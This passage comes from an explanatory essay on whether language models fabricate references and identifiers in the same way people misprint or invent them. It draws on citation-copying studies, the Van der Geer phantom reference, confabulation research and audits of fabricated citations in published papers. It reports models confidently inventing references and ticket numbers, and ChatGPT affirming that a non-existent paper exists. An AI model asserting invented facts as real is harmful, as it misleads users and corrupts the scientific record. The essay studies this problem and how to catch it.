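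People who misprint a reference might not be typical, so the researchers also built a model of how misprints spread. In this model, each new writer finds the paper in an existing reference list. With probability R the writer then takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. If N is the number of citations, T the number with a misprint and D the number of different misprints, the model gives

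R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D).

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper this is 0.23 × 4,105 ÷ 4,256, or about 22%. A more detailed analysis of all twelve papers gave 18%, with a 95% probability that the true figure was below 34%. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!*, which first presented the argument, concludes that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

There are several objections to this argument:

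- **Coincidence.** Some misprints are more likely than others, so two people could make the same one independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that a typical reference has more than 50 likely misprints. If each were equally common, about four of the 196 would match any given one, not 78.
- **Authors who repeat themselves.** A scientist may reuse a misprinted reference in several papers. Allowing for this raises the upper limit for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%.
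- **Copying without ignorance.** A person can read a paper and still copy the reference from somewhere more convenient. The researchers admit that they can't rule this out, and argue that not reading is the simpler explanation.

The first two objections make little difference to the result. The third is more serious, because the data is good evidence that people copied the reference but much weaker evidence about whether they read the paper.

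Other studies that Simkin and Roychowdhury review also found copying. In one, seven papers quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega that an earlier paper had misquoted in three places, and six of the seven repeated all three errors. In another, 148 papers cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had got wrong. Only 23% repeated the wrong title, though others may have copied a correct version from elsewhere.

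Copied misprints can also look like invented papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury analysed a dataset that seemed to contain 24,295 papers from the journal *Physical Review D*. They later found that 5,735 of these, almost a quarter, were misprinted references to other papers. The database had treated each misprint as a separate paper, and each had about three citations on average. Someone who looked up one of these entries would have found no such paper, although the original error was usually only a digit or so.

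### The Van der Geer reference

People have also spread a reference to a paper that never existed. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Kroonenberg, a Dutch statistician, noticed the reference because a former colleague was called Van de Geer. He couldn't find the article, and the closest real journal, the *Journal of Science Communication*, only started in 2002.

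The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their reference lists. In October 2017, a search of the Web of Science database found 398 citations of it. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those were in Procedia, a series Elsevier publishes.

Harzing found the likely explanation in a conference template. Authors had to replace the sample text with their own, and the sample reference list included the Van der Geer article. Some authors seem to have kept it as a model for their own entries and then forgotten to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the reference, so a low rate of carelessness would be enough to explain these citations.

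Forgotten templates don't explain every case. Harzing looked at the 20 most-cited papers that the database listed as citing the article, and could open 12 of them. In three, the reference was in the list but not in the text, as we would expect from a forgotten template. One paper didn't contain it at all. The other eight cited it in the text to support an unrelated claim. Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references, which make such errors hard to notice, and faulty typesetting software. For example, if a forgotten sample reference stays at the top of a numbered list, it may become reference 1, and a citation the author meant for another paper may then point to it.

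The count kept growing. Harzing's follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), puts it at over 500. According to a Rutgers University blog (2020), Google Scholar, which covers many more publications than Web of Science, showed 1,180 citations in November 2020.

Authors who cited Van der Geer probably didn't fabricate anything by the definitions used here, because they had a source, although it was a false one. Elsevier made up the reference, but only as an example. An audit that counted references to non-existent papers would still include every one of these citations, so it makes sense for Zhao and colleagues to subtract the level from before language models came into use.

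Databases can make such references look more genuine. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) explains that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create a record from the reference alone, which other people can then find and cite. He describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations, some in articles dated 2019 and 2021. Those dates would rule out ChatGPT as the source, but Tay isn't sure they are right, because the articles were very poor. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT about the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that had cited it.

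### When people make something up

In all these cases, people started from something they had read or heard. People also sometimes claim to know things without any such basis, but usually only by agreeing with something another person has suggested.

Psychologists measure over-claiming, the tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist, by asking people how familiar they are with a list of names and terms, some of which are made up. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed the method in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), in which about a fifth of the items were false. Many people claim to recognise at least a few of these. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) that people who considered themselves experts on finance were more likely to claim familiarity with made-up financial terms. In another experiment, taking an easy geography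 quiz made people feel more knowledgeable and more likely to claim to know places that don't exist.

Knowing a subject in general leads people to think they know a particular item, which resembles the view that a sense of familiarity misfires in models. But the participants only had to rate names on a list, not come up with a name or say what it meant.

Surveys can produce opinions in a similar way. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The wording was part of the cause, because it implied that the law was real and that an opinion was expected. Here too, the researchers supplied the law's name, and respondents only had to agree or disagree.

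People with clinical confabulation supply false details without knowing they are false or meaning to deceive anyone, usually because of brain damage that affects memory, as in Korsakoff's syndrome. In *Two Types of Confabulation* (1987), Michael Kopelman distinguishes spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which occurs when someone asks a question that tests the patient's memory. He suggests that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory, because healthy people make similar errors when they try to recall something after a long delay.

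Tests for confabulation, such as those by the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba, include questions that almost anyone would answer with "I don't know", like what they did on a certain date years ago. Some patients answer anyway, often by describing what they usually did at the time. These answers are specific, but they tend to come from habits or from real events at other times. The questions are mostly about the patient's own life, so they give little idea of whether the patient would invent a reference number.

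Kalai and colleagues point out that students also bluff in exams when guessing carries no penalty. In a multiple-choice exam, a student only has to pick one of the answers on the page, but in an essay, a student who remembers a finding and not who made it might write "Smith (1998)" and hope it is right. The student has then fabricated a reference without anyone suggesting it. It is hard to say how common this is, because examiners have little reason to look up references that students wrote from memory.

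People also invent identifiers to commit fraud, usually because they have something to gain and don't expect anyone to check. In 1998, the American magazine *The New Republic* published a story by Stephen Glass about a teenage hacker and a software company called Jukt Micronics, both of which he had invented. When other journalists couldn't find the company, Glass gave them a website he had made and a phone number that led to his brother. He knew the company was fake, so he could work out what a sceptical reader would check and prepare for it.

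## Whether machine fabrication is a different kind of error

People also fabricate names and references, though apparently much less often than models do. Stephen Glass invented a company to deceive his readers, and a student who makes up "Smith (1998)" in an exam is bluffing. People disagree about whether models just do the same thing more often, or whether their errors need a separate explanation and safeguards.

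### The case for a difference in kind

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that models' mistakes differ from people's in how strange they are, rather than in how common or serious they are. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and make more of them when tired. Someone who gets calculus questions wrong will also answer "I don't know" to some of them. Schneier and Sanders say that models' mistakes don't cluster around particular topics, and that models sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

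It matters whether machine fabrication is a different kind of error, because our safeguards suit the mistakes people make. Hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one, and they count the instruments afterwards. Similarly, check digits work best at catching the slips people make when they copy numbers.

Identifiers support this position in a way the essay doesn't mention. If a colleague gives you the wrong ticket number, you can usually ask where it came from and find the right one. A number invented by a model, such as PAY-3092, has no source to go back to. People who invent a number usually have a reason, such as committing fraud or passing an exam, whereas a model may do it in reply to an ordinary question.

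Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge some similarities between human and model errors. Small changes in wording can change both a model's answer and how people answer a survey. Models tend to guess familiar names, much as people give the first answer that comes to mind.

### The case that people do the same thing

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam, and attribute the difference between human and machine error to circumstances. They argue that people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is useful, while models are always in "test-taking" mode. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The chatbots also named three different universities.

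A student has the same incentive to guess as a model but is likely to stop at a surname and a year, because a detailed bluff takes effort and an examiner may know the literature. A model can produce a full title, university and date as easily as a surname. A student also knows the answer is a bluff, but it is unclear whether anything similar is true of a model.

The comparison with confabulation avoids that problem, because people who confabulate don't realise that what they say is false. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", which implies that a model perceives something. They suggest that models confabulate because their output is partly random. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, since a model that always picks the most likely token will still invent a ticket number.

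de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, give a fuller defence. They point out that both people and models fill gaps with plausible material, and that leading questions make both more likely to do so. Witnesses to a car crash may "remember" broken glass if someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. In the same way, a model may accept a false assumption in a prompt.

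They also describe a theory that people confabulate when a mental "editor" fails. The editor checks whether a memory fits the task and what the person has already remembered. de Boer and colleagues write that models have no built-in monitor like this, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer, which failed in the Karpathy example, is a partial equivalent. The comparison is therefore stronger than they claim, because in both cases a check fails to stop a false answer.

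However, they conclude that the behaviour is similar but the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Severe confabulation in people usually follows brain damage, while models fabricate when working normally. *Confabulation* (2024) cites research in which healthy people unintentionally made up details, but they had a source because they were changing a story they had heard.

AI researchers also use the word "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply it to wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they can change from one run to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to errors that persist no matter how the model is run. An invented package name that appears in every run is a confabulation by the second definition but not the first. Calling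 an invented identifier a confabulation therefore doesn't settle what kind of error it is.

### Five points of comparison

We can make the dispute more precise by comparing the errors themselves. This table sets the human errors described earlier against the references that models give from memory:

| | People copying numbers or references | Models recalling references |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true identifier | Usually one slip away | Often unrelated |
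| Rare facts | Little evidence | More fabrication |
| Expressed confidence | Usually no sign of doubt | Usually no sign of doubt |
| Repetition of a false item | Common, through copying | Rare for references, common for package names |
| Traceable source | Usually | Sometimes for parts of a reference |

The contrast in distance is the largest, but the two groups were doing different tasks. Verhoeff's bank staff had the right number in front of them, or had just heard it, while models that recall a reference from their weights have nothing to copy. When models do have something to copy, they make fewer errors than people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026), nine models repeated lists of up to 20 digits without a mistake, while people managed 6.88 digits on average.

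*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports an error between a near miss and a fabrication. In papers from four computing conferences, some references from 2025 had the right authors and location but a reworded title with the same meaning as the real one. The 2021 papers had no such titles. Authors in 2021 may have copied their references, whereas something in 2025 was reconstructing them from memory. People also tend to remember a sentence's meaning better than its wording.

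The evidence on rare facts contradicts Schneier and Sanders's claim that errors are scattered. If GPT-4o's fabrications in the test by Linardon and colleagues had been evenly scattered, about 14 of the 68 references on major depression would have been false, but only four were. For binge eating disorder, which researchers have studied less, the rate was 28%. That rate rose from 17% in general reviews to 46% in specialised ones, though general and specialised reviews did not differ significantly overall.

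Niimi's study also supports this, since GPT-4.1's references came closest to the real entries for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Models therefore make more of these errors at the edges of their knowledge, as Schneier and Sanders say people do. Their claim about models may hold better for other mistakes, since it covers models in general and their example of a strange error is a model suggesting that cabbages eat goats.

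The errors may still look random to a user. Someone who asks a colleague about an obscure disorder can tell from the colleague's hesitation that they are unsure. But a model may list a famous paper and an invented one in the same style, and the user can't see how often each subject appeared in its training data.

Expressed confidence therefore matters, but it varies a great deal between models. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested seven models on speech transcripts from people who had one hand in cold or warm water. The speakers read out unrelated sentences and mentioned pain only in occasional statements. Without those statements, the transcript gave no information about the speaker's level of pain, so any pain score was a guess.

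When the prompt was cooperative, six of the seven models declined to score nearly all of these transcripts. Under prompts that appealed to authority, the same model could decline from 18% to 100% of the time, depending on which of several equivalent wordings the researchers used. When forced to answer, most models gave low confidence. However, Llama 3.1 8B made up a confident score 76% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53% of the time, compared with at most 15% for any other model.

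Not all models are equally confident whether they are right or wrong. People also don't always reveal their ignorance, as the Cincinnati survey about a non-existent law found. Someone who miscopies a digit gives no warning either, because they don't know they have made an error. The real difference is that people who know they have no answer usually say so when they easily can, whereas only two of the 26 models in the biomedical reference test often declined to answer.

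Repetition is better evidence of how an error spread than of who made it. Misprinted citations of the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper recurred because people copied them from one another. Models rarely reproduced known fakes when Topaz and colleagues gave them passages that had once carried a fabricated reference. The similarity between the new titles and the old fakes averaged only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

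Everyone who uses a particular model uses the same weights, so a predictable invention, such as a made-up package name, can reach thousands of people who have never copied from one another. People share misconceptions too, but their memories differ, so they would seldom all invent the same name independently.

The sources of a fabrication are usually harder to trace than those of a misprint, but the audit by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence. Authors named in the estimated hallucinated citations were 22.2% less likely than authors in real citations to match the profile of an actual researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. We would expect this if models attach invented titles to names that appear often in their training data.

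This tilt towards prominent authors may have another cause, since the genuine references in the same papers also favoured them. Models may recommend well-known authors even when the work is real, or people who rely on models may tend to cite famous names anyway. In either case, the name has a source in a loose sense, because it belongs to someone who works in the field. But no single record explains the whole fabricated reference in the way that a real page number explains a misprinted one.

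### The rise in untraceable references

Published papers show how many of these errors get past authors and editors. Zhao and colleagues looked for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their first search matched 95.1% of them. They then removed entries that weren't academic works, corrected titles that their software had misread, and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the unmatched titles in Google Scholar.

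The share that remained unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues took this as the baseline for ordinary errors, such as formatting problems and works that no index covers, and counted only the excess above it:

| Archive | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, maths and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
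| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025. This figure assumes that the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total and where only 10% of papers were sampled.

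The link with language models is indirect but fairly strong. Research fields on arXiv with more signs of machine-assisted writing also had more untraceable citations (correlation 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs. Most of the affected papers had only a few untraceable citations among many real ones.

Topaz also led an audit of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team's software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, then searched four indexes for any title that didn't match. If the title existed, the team counted the wrong identifier as a reference error; otherwise, they counted the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in papers from January 2023 to February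 2026.

The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 by the end of 2025, and 56.9 in early 2026, a more than twelvefold rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

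Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of the size of the problem differ widely. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for the end of 2025 works out at about one fabricated reference in 7,600. The excess that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central was already about one in 370, or 20 times as high. Much of the gap probably exists because the *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed identifier, including any that were invented. Practical Neurology notes this limit and adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated (91%) but not how many fabricated references the software missed.

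The *Lancet* team also attributes the timing partly to publishing delays, because a paper takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. Publishing delays can't be the full explanation, since preprints don't wait for peer review and Zhao and colleagues found the same timing there. They suggest the rise may reflect newer AI tools that search for sources and write the references automatically.

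### Why a rising rate does not explain a single error

A higher rate of fabricated references shows that something has changed, but not which references the change produced. Suppose the 2023 rate of four per 10,000 papers represents everything unrelated to the change. Then 52.9 of the 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, or 93%, would be excess, and a fabricated reference from that period would have a 7% chance of being one that would have appeared anyway.

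The excess may also have several causes. The *Lancet* team mentions misconduct, changes in indexing and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two authors published 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills may also use language models, in which case both explanations would be true.

Bienz and colleagues met the same difficulty in their much smaller study. They found no untraceable citations in the 2021 papers and 38 in those from 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. They say it isn't possible to prove that a model produced any of them, because an author could have copied a false entry from a source like Google Scholar. One cited paper did exist as an upload on ResearchGate, with empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, so this wasn't simply a case of a model inventing a title. Someone had uploaded it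 on the day of the submission deadline for the conference whose paper cited it.

To explain a single error, we need to know how the text was written. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he used to polish one of his own papers inserted a false citation. The citation passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. He could identify the cause because he knew what he had written himself. The ChatGPT transcripts and sworn statements in *Mata v. Avianca* also made it possible to identify the cause.

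### What the difference means for checking

A check digit catches every single-digit error, but about one random number in ten will also pass the check. Looking up an identifier shows whether it exists, but not whether it is the right one.

Suppose that the payments team has used 4,000 of its 10,000 possible ticket numbers, spread evenly, and then adds a check digit to each one. Of 1,000 wrong numbers of each type, this many would get through:

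| Error | Lookup, no check digits | Check digit, no lookup | Lookup, with check digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit wrong | About 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Random fabrication | About 400 | About 100 | About 40 |
| Mix-up | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A check digit spreads the 4,000 tickets over 100,000 possible five-digit numbers, ten times as many as before, so a lookup is more likely to catch both slips and fabrications. This advantage disappears if a model applies the check-digit rule correctly. About 400 of its 1,000 fabrications would then pass both checks.

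To catch a mix-up, someone has to compare the record an identifier points to with what the writer meant, and the same check helps with fabricated references. In the test by Linardon and colleagues, most of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for invented papers would have passed a link checker, but anyone who compared the cited titles with the linked ones would have rejected them.

Even that comparison won't catch a quotation error or a reference whose details all belong to the same wrong paper. Someone has to read the source to catch either one.

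Invented references can also get into the databases that people use to check them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear as references in other papers. The last step of their own check accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would probably accept a nonexistent article cited as widely as the Van der Geer one. This makes their estimate more conservative and shows how a fabrication can become harder to detect once people copy it. It is safer to look up an identifier in the registry that issued it than in a search engine that builds entries from other papers' reference lists.

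Few false references are removed after publication. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit. Few are removed before publication either. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

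Some checks work better on models and others on people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, which most people wouldn't tolerate. This often exposes invented references, but not package names that the model invents every time. Asking where an identifier came from works better on people, who can often find the email or page they copied. A model without a source may produce another fabrication, as ChatGPT did when Mata's lawyers asked it for the text of *Varghese*.

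### An experiment that would separate the two views

A fair test would give people and models the same records to learn. Researchers could make up 200 faults and give each a random four-digit ticket number. People would study the list over several days, and a model would train on text containing it. Some tickets would appear once and others many times. The researchers would adjust the amount of study until people and the model each recalled about half of the numbers, because otherwise any difference in the type of error might come from how much each had learned.

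They would then ask for the ticket numbers without giving anyone access to the list, and would also ask about some faults that weren't on it. In one condition, everyone would have to give a number. In another, they could answer "I don't know", and a wrong answer would lose points. Each answer would include a confidence rating. A second test a week later would show whether the same wrong numbers were given again.

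The baseline for the results is random guessing, which lands within one slip of the right number about 0.4% of the time and on another ticket on the list about 2% of the time. If people's wrong answers did both much more often than that and models' did not, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind. If both groups made the same types of error but models guessed more often when they could have abstained, the difference would be in their willingness to answer. If people who had to answer produced the same sort of numbers as models, circumstances would explain much of the difference.

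Wang and colleagues made part of this comparison by giving 50 people and nine models the same ten memory tasks. The models' scores were close to perfect, even when the prompt told them to imitate a person. When models had to summarise what they had seen in four short notes and answer from the notes alone, their scores became much more like people's, especially on short-term memory tasks such as repeating digits, but their patterns of forgetting didn't always match. A model can therefore make about as many errors as a person without making the same ones.

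That study tested material the participants had just seen, though, so it provides little evidence about facts learned long before. Participants in the digit task were also never asked for a number they hadn't been shown, and they received a flat $20, so a wrong guess didn't reduce their pay. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* asked models for numbers they couldn't have learned, but it didn't ask people to make the same guesses.

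Tickets that both people and models half remember would give the most informative comparison. A person or model with no information about a ticket can only guess or abstain, so their wrong guesses should look much the same. A person with partial knowledge may remember that the number started with 48 and guess the rest, or confuse it with the number of the ticket above it on the list. If a model made the same errors at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that its mistakes are of a different kind.
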